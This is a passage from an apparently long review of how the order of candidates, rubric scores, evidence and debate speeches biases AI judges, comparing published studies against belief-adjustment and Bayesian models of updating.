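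The judges used the "equal" option somewhat selectively, since pairs they called equal in both orders were on average more similar than pairs for which they chose a winner both times. But how often a judge chooses "equal" also depends on its settings. In single runs on identical pairs, GPT-OSS-120b chose it 12.7% of the time with low reasoning effort and 2.3% with high effort.

With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 said "equal" for only one of the 1,200 pairs, yet its reversals rose from 53% to 70%. The wording that offered the "equal" option seems to have strengthened the model's preference for whichever summary came first. Zarei and colleagues got much lower disagreement by combining the option with written analysis of each summary, but they also got fewer clear winners.

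### How the direction varies

It is no longer safe to assume that a judge favours the first answer, though early reports, from 2023, mostly described judges that did. *BayesJudge* tested three judges on pairs of news summaries from SummEval, a collection of summaries with human ratings, and all three tended to favour the summary shown second.

Zhang and colleagues report a coefficient β that is half of b, so the table lists 2β. The table also shows the chance that the second slot wins when two summaries are equally good and the judge does not call a tie, followed by the number of pairs on which the judge chose the same slot twice.

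| Judge | b | Second slot's chance with equal summaries | First slot twice | Second slot twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.22 | 55% | 38 | 68 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.14 | 76% | 27 | 273 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −4.70 | 99% | 1 | 794 |

For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the range of plausible values for the slot preference included zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost always picked the summary that came second. A summary in the first slot would have needed a quality advantage of 4.7 to have an even chance of winning. Without a slot preference, a summary with that advantage would win 99% of the time.

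This evidence doesn't show that Claude Haiku 4.5 generally favors the second slot. Its net slot preference was only 0.041 in the MT-Bench comparison by Norman and colleagues, which used answers to chat questions and a different prompt. Zhang and colleagues told their judges to output a single letter, with no written analysis before the verdict. Either the type of material or the prompt could affect the preference. Flips in opposite directions could also have canceled out in the MT-Bench figure, and Cai and colleagues found Claude Haiku 4.5 among the five most order-sensitive of their 21 judges on chat comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers.

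Other judges show similar variation. GPT-4o-mini favoured the second summary in *BayesJudge* and in both of Zarei and colleagues' layouts, but it favoured the first answer on most questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?*. That paper also reports significant position effects for GPT-4.1-mini on 24 of 29 questions but no clear preference overall, since strong effects on individual questions can nearly cancel out in the average.

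*LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers, compared eight judges on two versions of each answer. Most favoured the version shown second, while Llama-4-Maverick favoured the one shown first. GPT-5.4 was the only judge with no clear position preference in either of the paper's two conditions, though it had one of the larger position preferences on MT-Bench. Cai and colleagues likewise found that b varied in size and sign across judges.

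None of these tests fully isolates the effect of position. The prompts in *BayesJudge* and in the summary study always label the first candidate A and the second B, so a preference for the first slot could partly be a preference for the letter A. This hardly matters to someone running a benchmark, because the result depends on the order either way, but it does matter for explanations based on how a transformer processes early and late text, since a preference for a letter would have a different cause.

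### The order of scores and criteria in a rubric

Xu and colleagues found position bias in written lists of scores when they tested six open-weight judges on four datasets of chat answers, stories and summaries.

Swapping two items is not enough when there are five scores, so the researchers used ten orders of the list, with each score appearing in each position twice. A judge that responded only to the content would choose each position 20% of the time.

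On the summaries, GPT-OSS-20B chose the first position 28% of the time and the last 17%. Gemma-3-27B favored the last position, choosing it 31% of the time and the first position 12%. GPT-OSS-120B chose each close to 20% of the time. Most judges kept the same preference across datasets, so the direction of the bias seems more stable here than in pairwise judging, although every dataset used the same style of prompt.

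The researchers also fitted a version of the slot model for several options. The probability of choosing a score is proportional to

e^(γ + β + α),

where γ is how well the score's description fits the answer, β is the judge's general tendency to give that score, and α is the pull of its position in the list. Adding α improved the fit significantly in 23 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset.

Suppose two scores fit an answer equally well, the judge has no general preference between them, and α is 0.7 higher for the last position than for the first. The judge will choose the score in the last position about twice as often, because e^0.7 is about 2. This judge will be too generous if the list runs from 1 to 5 and too harsh if it runs from 5 to 1.

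Changing the number of score options did not remove the bias. For five of the six judges, the bias was weakest with three or five options and stronger with two or nine. Gemma-3-27B's bias roughly doubled when the number of options rose from five to nine. The bias also appeared with only two options, which is relevant to rubrics that ask for a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion.

When one prompt asks for scores on several criteria, such as coherence and relevance, the order of the criteria can also affect the scores. Xu and colleagues varied this order while keeping the scoring scale fixed. In 58 of 60 tests, a criterion's average score depended significantly on its place in the list. The gap between its best and worst positions was typically 0.2 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale, and the largest was 0.8.

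These shifts can change which answer wins. The researchers ranked four candidate answers to each prompt, once using the usual 1-to-5 list and once using the average over the ten orders. The top candidate changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Even GPT-OSS-120B, which had the weakest overall position bias, changed its top candidate on 21% to 38% of prompts.

The percentages may overstate the practical effect. A judge using one fixed list gives whole-number scores, so two answers can easily tie for first place. Averaging over ten orders will often separate them, so some of the changes could be broken ties rather than true reversals. But a training method that rewards only the highest-scoring answer has to break ties, and the order of the list can still affect which answer it picks.

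### Slot preference and the weight of early evidence

Some researchers, including Zarei and colleagues, use "primacy" for a preference for the first slot. A small extension of the model shows how to tell this preference apart from extra weight on early evidence. Let q₁ and q₂ be the merits of the first and second answers, positive for a good answer and negative for a bad one. If the judge gives the first answer's merits 1.5 times as much weight, the log-odds that the first answer wins are

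1.5q₁ − q₂.

For two equally good answers with q = 2, this is 1, so the first answer wins 73% of the time. For two equally bad answers with q = −2, it is −1, so the first answer wins 27% of the time, because its faults count for more. With a slot pull of b = 1, the first answer would instead win 73% of the time in both cases. If a benchmark contained equal numbers of such good and bad pairs, the judge that overweights early material would show no overall slot preference. Researchers could distinguish the two effects by reporting results for good and bad pairs separately.

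The pairwise results are therefore weak evidence about how a judge will assess a long record. They give reason to expect some sensitivity to order, but little basis for predicting its direction, which changed between judges, tasks and even layouts of the same prompt. They also do not test the belief-adjustment model's predictions, which concern positive and negative evidence about a single claim.

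The rubric results apply more directly to long transcripts, because a judge scoring one may choose from the same kind of list. If a long record makes the judge less sure which score fits, each score's position in the list could matter more, just as position matters more when two candidates are close. Xu and colleagues used datasets of short texts, so their results can't show whether this happens.

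A swap test can also miss a serious bias within a record. Suppose a judge compares two long agent transcripts and gives most weight to the opening steps of each. Swapping the transcripts does not change the order of the steps inside them, so the judge could choose the same winner both times and pass the test while giving too little weight to a failure near the end of the transcript it prefers.

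## Order of the evidence when a judge reads everything at once

Most of the experiments below use end-of-sequence judging. With this method, the belief-adjustment model predicts that short sets of mixed evidence produce primacy in simple tasks and recency in complex ones. AI judges have shown both effects, but when two sources contradict each other, they usually give more weight to the later one.

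### One strong result among neutral ones

The most careful measurement of position effects comes from EDB-Bio, a benchmark in which models judge biological hypotheses from published experimental results. A hypothesis might be that a drug makes a gene more active in one type of cancer cell. The judge reads results for related drugs, genes and cells, then gives the probability that a direct test would support the hypothesis. In the position test described earlier, Igoe and colleagues moved one strong supporting result among nine neutral ones. They compared the judge's probability when that result was at position 1 with the average when it was at positions 4, 7 and 10.

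They measured belief in decibans, a unit that Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good introduced for weighing evidence:

belief in decibans = 10 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)).

A probability of 0.5 is 0 decibans, and odds of ten to one are 10 decibans. Decibans are log-odds multiplied by a constant, and one deciban equals 0.23 units of natural log-odds. Adding one deciban multiplies the odds by 1.26, which raises a probability from 50% to 56%, or from 90% to 92%.

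The table shows how much more each model's belief moved when the result came first than it did on average when the result came later. Positive values indicate primacy. The last column gives what the belief would be with the result in position 1 if the average for the later positions were 50%.

| Model | Effect of coming first (decibans) | 95% interval | Equivalent belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibis0, classifier | +1.01 | +0.82 to +1.22 | 55.8% |
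| Qwen3, no written reasoning | +0.69 | +0.21 to +1.18 | 54.0% |
| Qwen3, written reasoning | +0.20 | +0.11 to +0.30 | 51.2% |
| Ibis0, no written reasoning | +0.18 | +0.10 to +0.26 | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | −0.03 | −0.29 to +0.23 | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | −0.37 to −0.18 | 48.4% |
| Ibis0, written reasoning | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.21 | 48.4% |

Four models moved further when the result came first, and two when it came later. GPT-5.6-sol showed no clear effect. Even the ends of its interval correspond to a difference of less than 2 percentage points at a belief of 50%, so any average effect in that model is small.

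Ibis0 is a family of three models that Igoe and colleagues trained from Qwen3, an open-weight model, to give accurate probabilities. Two of them state a probability in words. The third, the classifier, showed the largest order effect of all. Much like a classic reward model, it outputs a single number instead of predicting the next word.

The classifier was also the most accurate forecaster. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, was 0.177. Always answering 50% would give 0.25, and both GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 did worse than that. A judge can therefore be more accurate than others and still depend more on the order of the evidence. An ordinary accuracy test doesn't measure this dependence because it presents each case in only one order.

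The single output may not be the cause of the large effect, since the classifier was also trained differently. It learned directly from labelled outcomes, while the other two versions learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on squared error. Reinforcement learning seems to have reduced the effect, which fell from +0.69 decibans in Qwen3 without written reasoning to +0.18 in the matching version of Ibis0.

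An effect of one deciban is notable in this benchmark because the evidence does not move the models far. In a separate test, reading 16 results moved the classifier an average of 3.65 decibans towards the truth, and its position effect is more than a quarter of that. The equivalent fraction is about a fifth for Claude Opus 5, which moved only 1.39 decibans, and about a sixth for Qwen3 without written reasoning, which moved 4.37. These comparisons are rough, because the 16 results did not all point the same way, but they show that a model that reacts strongly to all evidence can have a position effect that is large in decibans and modest relative to its other movements.

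Writing out the reasoning before answering shifted the order effect toward recency by almost the same amount in both pairs of models (−0.49 decibans for Qwen3 and −0.45 for Ibis0). Igoe and colleagues describe this as a reduction in bias. That is accurate for Qwen3, although the interval for its shift (−0.96 to −0.01) barely excludes zero, but in Ibis0 the shift turned slight primacy into slightly larger recency. Asking a judge to reason first may change the direction of an order effect without making it smaller.

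"Primacy" also describes some of these models better than others. In Ibis0 without written reasoning, the result had about as much influence at position 10 as at position 1, and less in between. This looks more like the "lost in the middle" pattern than a preference for early evidence.

Claude Opus 5's recency effect is weak compared with the discounting in the bead simulation described earlier, in which people kept 88% of their previous log-odds at each step. If the strong result was worth 3 decibans, a judge that kept 98% at each step would show an effect of about −0.27.

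A test with conflicting results would be closer to the psychologists' experiments. Igoe and colleagues paired a supporting result with its mirror image and showed each pair in both orders. But they averaged the two orders, because they were testing whether the effect of the pair equals the sum of the separate effects. The pair's effect differed from that sum by 4.16 decibans for the classifier, which is four times its position effect, by 7.54 for Qwen3 without written reasoning, and by only 0.26 for GPT-5.6-sol. A judge can therefore combine evidence inconsistently even after averaging has removed the effect of order.

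### Lists of good and bad traits

*On Psychology of AI* repeated Asch's experiment with three chatbots in January 2025. Each of its 200 test cases described two job candidates with the same three favourable and three unfavourable adjectives. The favourable ones came first for one candidate and last for the other.

The models first saw both candidates together and had to choose one to interview. In a second experiment, they saw one candidate at a time and rated from 1 to 5 whether to interview that person.

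| Outcome | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the candidate with good traits first | 65.5% | 47.5% | 0% |
| Chose the candidate with bad traits first | 31% | 47.5% | 0% |
| No choice | 3.5% | 5% | 100% |
| Rated good traits first higher | 9.5% | 1.5% | 5% |
| Rated bad traits first higher | 23% | 59% | 17.5% |
| Gave equal ratings | 67.5% | 39.5% | 77.5% |

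When choosing between candidates, GPT-4o showed primacy, as Asch's participants had, and Gemini was evenly split. Claude refused every time, pointing out that the two candidates had the same traits.

In the ratings, by contrast, all three models more often gave the higher score to the candidate whose good traits came last, a recency effect. The split was 46 cases to 19 for GPT-4o, 118 to 3 for Gemini and 35 to 10 for Claude. Random variation does not easily explain these splits, because it should favour each order about equally.

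Order may have had an effect even in the many cases where the ratings were equal, because on a five-point scale a shift of less than half a point will often disappear when the model picks a whole number. The model's probabilities for each score would be a more sensitive measure.

GPT-4o's reversal is the most useful finding for anyone designing a judge, because the adjectives were the same in both experiments and only the task changed. One possible explanation, from the belief-adjustment model, is that rating a person on a scale resembles estimation, in which each new impression shifts the belief towards it. If GPT-4o in effect updates as it reads, the last traits will count for more. But this doesn't explain why the choice task produced primacy. A side-by-side comparison may lead a model to rely on how each description begins, but the experiment can't test that. The models tested are also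 nearly two years old, and the ratings used only one prompt.

### An attachment that contradicts the text

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Judgments*, studied conflicts between an attachment (an image or a speech recording) and a user's description of it. For example, a photograph showed a cup of one colour and the description gave another. Each prompt contained an instruction to answer from the attachment, then the attachment and the description, and then a question with two possible answers. The researchers swapped only the order of the attachment and the description, and tested both ways of assigning the answers to the letters A and B.

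Three vision models and three speech models each answered questions from two datasets, with 240 examples per dataset. Given only the attachment, the models answered 88% to 99% of questions correctly. Adding a description that conflicted with the attachment lowered accuracy, but much less when the attachment came last. Putting the attachment last increased how often the model followed it by 9.8 to 28.1 percentage points across all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

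On one set of photographs, the vision model Idefics3 gave the answer supported by the image 67% of the time when the image came first and 95% when it came last. Putting the evidence last also helped Qwen2-Audio on one set of recordings, but it still followed them only 31% of the time, compared with 6% when they came first.

These are clear errors, since the prompt had already specified which source to trust. In the vision tests, the researchers added an instruction to prioritise the image if the two sources conflicted. The order effect was then between 89% and 145% of its original size, so in some cases it grew. With Qwen2-Audio, strengthening the priority instruction increased the effect from 27.5 to 34.6 points.

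When the description agreed with the attachment, order changed accuracy by less than one point in 10 of the 12 combinations. This fits the belief-adjustment model's prediction that order has no effect on consistent evidence, but the support is weak because accuracy was usually close to 100% in both orders, which left little room for a difference. Unrelated descriptions were a better control for the swap itself. They produced changes of −2.1 to +5.8 points, too small to explain the effect of conflict.

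The results are less consistent for text alone. When Li and colleagues replaced the image with a correct description and swapped the order of that description and the conflicting one, the effect of order ranged from −11.4 to +55.6 points across combinations. Most AI judges read only text, so the consistent recency effect found with attachments may not apply to them.

Distance from the question may partly explain the order effect. Adding 64 or 256 meaningless tokens between the image and the description increased the effect in five of six combinations, as expected if sources closer to the question have an advantage, but reduced it in the sixth.

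### When the instructions move too

Li and colleagues also explain why an earlier benchmark, Words or Vision, had reported the opposite result for one model. That benchmark switched the order of the image and a block of text containing the conflicting description, the task instructions and a warning that the text might be wrong. Moving the image to the end therefore also moved the instructions to the beginning.

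Li and colleagues found the same reversal when they used that layout with a small Qwen vision model. Moving the image last reduced correct answers from 42.6% to 28.9%. They then kept the instructions and warning in front of both sources and moved only the evidence. On the 807 examples where the model could answer correctly from either source alone, putting the image last lowered the share of answers that followed the image by 28.6 points in the original layout but raised it by 9.5 points in the corrected one.

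A badly designed swap can thus reverse the apparent direction of an order effect. For an AI judge, the rubric and task description should stay in the same place while the evidence moves.

### Text against numbers

Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, gave seven open-weight language models a series of 16 numbers and a summary in words, and asked them to predict whether a risk score would be above or below 0.5 at the next time step. The numbers and the summary supported opposite answers.

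The models were generally more accurate when the correct source came second. This effect was much larger for text than for numbers, which the Qwen3 models relied on heavily wherever they appeared. The four Qwen3 models had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and their size did not consistently determine which source they favoured.

In another test, both sources had timestamps and the newer one was always right, so a model could have used the dates and ignored the sources' order in the prompt. Most models followed the dates fairly well, and Gemma was accurate in either order. The others still tended to do better when the newer source came last.

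The largest effects came from a false forecast attributed to an outside tool. According to the prompt, the tool had analysed the same observations as the model, and those observations supported the right answer. Qwen3 and Gemma models often had close to zero accuracy when the observations came before the forecast, but were substantially more accurate when the observations came after it. The forecast influenced Llama and Mistral much less.

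These were artificial cases with simple trends, and the models were small, so the error rates are weak evidence about current frontier judges. The near-zero scores do show that the models consistently followed the forecast when there was a conflict, rather than guessing, which would have scored about 50%.

Order can also affect AI judges that decide whether an AI agent may take an action. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, found that most of the judges they tested changed a substantial share of their decisions when given the same evidence in a different order.

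### Speaking order in debates

Order effects are harder to study in a debate because the order changes what the speakers say. The second speaker can answer the first, and the last speaker can attack an argument without facing a reply. If the last speaker wins more often, the judge may be giving too much weight to late text, or the last speaker may have made a better case. Moving the speeches around would not show which, since a rebuttal makes little sense before the argument it rebuts.

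In *Debatrix*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 transcripts of 22 competitive debates, each with two teams that spoke in the first half and two in the second. GPT-4 judged each debate three times and never chose a team from the first half. It gave 56 of its 66 verdicts to the team that spoke last and the other 10 to the team that spoke second to last.

The official judges reached very different verdicts. Many of the debates had two official winners. If one of them were chosen at random each time, the last team would win an average of 10.5 debates out of 66, and the two closing teams together would win 24.

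Liang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 found the last speaker more convincing because nobody could reply. But the official judges heard the same unanswered rebuttals and seldom preferred the last team. So any advantage the last team had in argument can't fully explain GPT-4's verdicts. GPT-4 may have overvalued unanswered points, or text near the end of the prompt, and the experiment can't separate the two.

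Another approach is to hold the debate with the speaking order reversed. *Debate-to-Detect* (Han, Zheng and Tang, 2025) did this in a system where GPT-4o agents argue over whether a news story is real or fake and other GPT-4o agents score the two sides. Reversing the order changed 12 of 200 verdicts, while renaming the sides from "Affirmative" and "Negative" to "Supporter" and "Skeptic" changed nine.

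Some of these 12 changes were probably noise, because the debaters' wording can vary between runs, so they are little evidence of an order effect. The stability may come from the neutral summary of the whole debate that an agent writes before the scoring. The advantage of replying and a preference for early text may also have partly cancelled out. Han and colleagues tested the reliability of the whole system, so their test does not isolate how the judges weigh early and late text.

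Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) largely avoided the problem in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. In each round, two AI debaters wrote their arguments at the same time, having seen only the earlier rounds. Neither could reply to the other within a round, so the researchers could swap the debaters in the transcript without changing the arguments. They reported strong biases in AI judges and had each debate judged in both orders to offset position bias. The swap changes which debater comes first in each round but keeps the rounds in order, so it is close to the pairwise tests described earlier.

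### Human and AI judges on the same debates

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge AI-written debates about detective stories. One side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. People chose correctly 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. So they chose the first speaker about 60% of the time whichever side was right, even though the second speaker had the last word.

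The difference is statistically significant if each participant counts as an independent observation, but the study used only four stories. In two of them, the correct side always spoke first, and in the other two it always spoke second. The stories where it spoke first may have been easier. To separate the effect of speaking order from that of story difficulty, the researchers would have had to produce each story's debate in both orders.

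While preparing the study, Liu and colleagues also had six AI models judge the same 68 debates. They list the models' decisions but do not analyse them by speaking order. Grouping them that way gives the opposite pattern to the human results. The models were right 43% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 63% when it spoke second.

| AI judge | Chose the second speaker |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 76% |
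| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% |

People and models judged the same debates but leaned in opposite directions. A difference in strength between the two cases could explain this only if the cases also persuaded people and models differently. People and models may have different order biases, which is relevant to anyone who wants to use human verdicts to check AI judges.

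There is still little evidence of how large the effect is in AI judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the first speaker in all 34 debates about two of the stories, and the second speaker in 30 of the 34 about the other two. Its verdicts depended mainly on the story, so the 68 debates are closer to four independent cases. The researchers also used the models' decisions to select the debates. Most of the debates contained a deliberate rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, and the researchers kept a version only if the trick swayed at least one model and put none off. The rule applied equally to both speakers, so it does not obviously favour the second.

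### Comparison with the predictions for single verdicts

The trait lists and the conflicts between two sources come closest to testing the prediction that short, simple, mixed evidence produces primacy. The table treats all the tasks as simple, although that is debatable for the series of numbers.

| Evidence | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Good and bad traits, choice between two people | Primacy | Primacy in GPT-4o, no difference in Gemini, no answer from Claude |
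| Good and bad traits, separate ratings | Primacy | Recency in all three models |
| Attachment against text | Primacy | Recency in all 12 combinations |
| Text against text | Primacy | Direction varies |
| Text against numbers | Primacy | Mostly recency |

The prediction fails more often than it succeeds. Task complexity may be a reasonable defence of the theory when the material is a recording or a series of numbers, but much less so when it is six adjectives. Such lists are among the simplest materials in the psychological literature, and the people in Asch's experiment showed primacy with them.

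A better defence is that a language model takes in evidence sequentially even when it gives only one verdict. Because of the causal mask, it processes each piece in light of the earlier ones, much like a person who updates while reading. The belief-adjustment model would then predict recency even for a single verdict on a simple task. This fits the ratings and the attachments, but it doesn't explain GPT-4o's preference for good traits first or the varying results for two texts. Accepting this defence also means dropping the theory's most distinctive claim about single verdicts, that making the task more complex changes the direction of the effect.

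EDB-Bio is a less direct test because it surrounds one strong result with neutral ones rather than contradictory ones. If the first item helps set the anchor, a strong result should count for more at the start, as it did in four of the seven models. Only GPT-5.6-sol clearly fits the belief-adjustment equation for step-by-step updating, in which the position of the strong result makes no difference. Claude Opus 5 fits the weighted Bayesian model with discounting, in which later evidence counts for more, and so does Ibis0 when it writes out its reasoning. No single account fits all seven models, and Ibis0 showed a different pattern without written reasoning.

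The debates do not help decide between these accounts, because the speakers' replies are part of the evidence. None of the studies presented the same conflicting facts in both a simple and a complex form, so the predicted switch from primacy to recency remains untested in AI judges.

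## Order when a judge scores step by step or remembers earlier scores

A judge can see earlier scores in three situations: when it updates its verdict on one claim as evidence arrives, when it rescores a revised piece of work, and when it scores a series of unrelated items in one session.

The belief-adjustment model's prediction of recency applies only when the judge is revising its verdict on one claim. An earlier score for the same item is more like a second opinion, which may deserve some weight. Other items in the session are not evidence about the current item, so they should not affect its score.

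### How far each piece of evidence moves a belief

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, showed seven open-weight models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, 100 flips of a biased coin. The flips arrived one per turn, and after each one the researchers recorded the probability the model gave to heads on the next. A Bayesian who starts by treating every bias as equally likely would give

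p(next flip is heads) = (1 + number of heads) / (2 + number of flips).

After six heads in eight flips, this is 0.7, whatever order the heads came in.

The models usually moved their estimates in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, while larger ones often moved towards 0 or 1 when the Bayesian estimate was still moderate. Neither error by itself makes the order of evidence matter, provided the model keeps its previous estimate intact when it updates.

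The researchers also put each history in a single prompt. Some of the smaller models then gave visibly different estimates than they had in the running conversation, though the gap shrank as models got larger. Response mode can therefore change a verdict, at least in small models. The experiment doesn't show whether early or late flips had more influence, because the researchers didn't compare histories that had the same number of heads in different orders.

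In another test, models predicted which side an online community would take in a personal conflict. They favoured the person telling the story more when they replied as the story unfolded than when they only read the same material. A judge that takes part in a conversation may therefore update differently from one that reads the transcript afterwards.

*Elicitation Matters* does vary the order in its comparison of language models with a Gaussian process. The language models predicted an unknown curve from a few points, which arrived with the most informative first, the least informative first or in random order. The Gaussian process became steadily more certain, while the language models' confidence fell before it recovered, and fell to its lowest level sooner when the informative points came first. Unlike the Gaussian process, the language models could end up with different predictions from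 the same points.

The fall in confidence is odd because each new exact measurement can only rule out curves. In two other orders, one point contradicted the others. Confidence recovered least when that point came late, which looks like a recency effect. But the researchers chose the point using the Gaussian process's predictions, so the two orders may not have contained the same contradiction. The paper does not report a general direction for the order effect.

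### Commitment to a first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, separated the effect of a model seeing its own earlier answer from the effect of new evidence. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was correct for a city and recorded its confidence. They then gave it advice from a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%. The advice supported the first answer, opposed it or was blank. In half the conditions, the researchers hid the first answer by replacing it with "xx".

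Gemma changed its earlier answer 13.1% of the time when that answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. When the advice opposed its answer, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. When the advice was blank, Gemma never changed a visible answer. Showing Gemma its answer raised its confidence by about 0.21, even though the answer contained no new information.

In a separate task, Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5% of these wrong answers but only 8.8% of its own, so it was not simply copying.

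In a judge that keeps a running score, this commitment would work against the predicted recency.

### Overreaction to opposition

Opposing advice still changed Gemma's confidence too much. With the first answer hidden, its confidence changed 2.58 times as much as an ideal Bayesian observer's. For supporting advice, the ratio was only 1.095. Kumaran and colleagues estimated a ratio of 2.0 for opposing advice when the answer was visible, after subtracting the confidence boost from seeing it.

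Suppose the model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. Under Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should fall to 63%. A drop 2.58 times as large would leave it at 37%, so the model would switch answers.

This asymmetry fits the contrast effect quite well. The model usually picks the answer it considers more likely, so its belief in that answer starts above 0.5 and can fall further than it can rise. In the belief-adjustment equation with α = β = 1, supporting advice of strength 0.77 raises a belief S by 0.77(1 − S), and opposing advice of the same strength lowers it by 0.77S. The table compares these changes with Bayes' rule for an adviser with 80% accuracy.

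| Starting confidence | Rise, Bayes' rule | Rise, equation | Ratio | Drop, Bayes' rule | Drop, equation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 1.1 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 1.6 |
| 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 1.1 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 2.1 |
| 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 1.1 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 3.3 |

The value 0.77 comes from fitting the response to supporting advice, and the drops then follow from the equation. They match the measured ratio of 2.58 only roughly, because the measured ratios average over many levels of confidence and accuracy.

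The weighted Bayesian model does about as well. If a model keeps 70% of its old log-odds and gives new evidence 1.5 times its proper weight, the ratios over the same range are 1.0 to 1.2 for support and 1.6 to 2.6 for opposition.

Advice with 50% accuracy separates the two accounts better. On a question with two options, such advice carries no information, so Bayes' rule leaves the belief unchanged. The weighted Bayesian model can pull the belief towards 0.5 but not past it. Yet when its first answer was hidden, Gemma usually switched after opposing advice of this kind if its starting confidence was below 0.77. The belief-adjustment equation can produce this if Gemma treats disagreement itself as evidence of strength −0.35, which would lower a starting confidence of 0.77 to 0.77 × 0.65 = 0.50. But a general tendency to give way to disagreement would produce the same behaviour.

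GPT-4o showed both the commitment and the overreaction. But each question came with only one piece of advice, so the experiment could not test order and supports only one part of the recency prediction. If the equation held for two opposite pieces of advice, each of strength 0.77, the two orders would differ by 0.77 × 0.77 = 0.59, which should be easy to detect.

Models can also underreact to contrary evidence. *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark of conclusions that new facts can overturn, found statistically significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning when new evidence conflicted with an existing belief. One of the two exceptions was an artefact of the order of the questions. On one type of reasoning, the bias nearly disappeared when Qwen3-32B reasoned at length before answering. The same model might therefore defer too readily to another model's opinion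 but keep its own conclusion when the facts change.

### Prosecution first or defence first

*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the mirrored-order test of a running verdict. The researchers divided trial records from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court, into separate pieces of evidence, and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled how strongly each piece supported guilt. Six other models then played the court, receiving the evidence in three rounds and deciding after each round whether to convict. One condition presented the most incriminating evidence first, and the other reversed the order.

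Conviction rates were higher when the incriminating evidence came first. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as a primacy effect and report that it persisted when they told the models to follow Bayes' rule.

Part of the gap between the conditions comes from differences in the evidence seen so far rather than its order. When instructed to follow Bayes' rule, GPT-5 convicted in 87.0% of cases after the first round if the incriminating evidence came first, and in 21.9% if it came last. These verdicts should have differed, since they were based on different evidence. GPT-5 had seen the same evidence in both conditions only after the third round, so only a gap at that stage counts as primacy.

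The researchers also report that conviction rates fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence, and treat this as a departure from Bayes' rule. But a Bayesian's belief in guilt would also fall if the later evidence favoured the defendant. If the later evidence was weakly incriminating, the fall was a mistake. The averaging version of the belief-adjustment model predicts this mistake, because an item weaker than the current belief pulls that belief down. Either way, a sharp fall is hard to explain if the court ignored late evidence.

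If the primacy holds up in the final round, it contradicts the prediction that running verdicts lead to recency. One possible cause is that the judge sticks to its first verdict. Another is that it gives early evidence more weight even without a running verdict, as Igoe and colleagues found in four of the seven models they tested.

### Rescoring with the old score in view

Developers often have a judge score a draft, send it back for revision and score it again. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the old score affects the new one. Eight judges scored 20 texts from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4. The plain prompt contained the task, the answer and the rubric. A second prompt added that the answer was a revision. A third also gave an attempt number and a prior score, which the researchers drew at random between 0 and 3.99.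 The answer was the same in all three prompts.

All eight judges gave lower average scores with the prior score than with the plain prompt, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero for seven of them.

| Judge | Change in score | Change in pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3 points |
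| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −6 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | No clear change |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | No clear change |

The new scores moved towards the old ones. But every old score was below the pass mark, so the experiment cannot show whether a high old score would raise the new one.

It also doesn't isolate the effect of the earlier score, because the third prompt added an attempt number and changed the layout of the information about the revision. A judge might mark down a fourth attempt regardless of its earlier score. Kapetanovic and colleagues note that separating these effects would require a matching prompt with an irrelevant number in it.

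A partial check is whether lower old scores lead to lower new ones. If a judge gives the old score a weight of k, then

new score = (1 − k) × own score + k × old score.

On one summary, GPT-4.1's score rose by 0.27 for each extra point in the old score. Its own score was 4.25 and the old scores averaged 2.48, so with k = 0.27 the formula predicts a drop of about 0.47. The actual drop was 0.43, so this looks like ordinary anchoring on the old score.

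On a piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average score fell from 5.00 to 4.36. The first digit of its score changed from mostly 5 to almost always 4, and hardly differed between an old score of 1.0 and one of 3.9. Here the judge seems to have reacted more to seeing a failed attempt, or to the extra information in general, than to the value of the old score. Each pattern comes from a single text, so it is unclear which is more common.

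Giving an old score some weight may be rational, because nothing in the judge's input showed that the score was random. But a developer who wants an independent second score will not get one.

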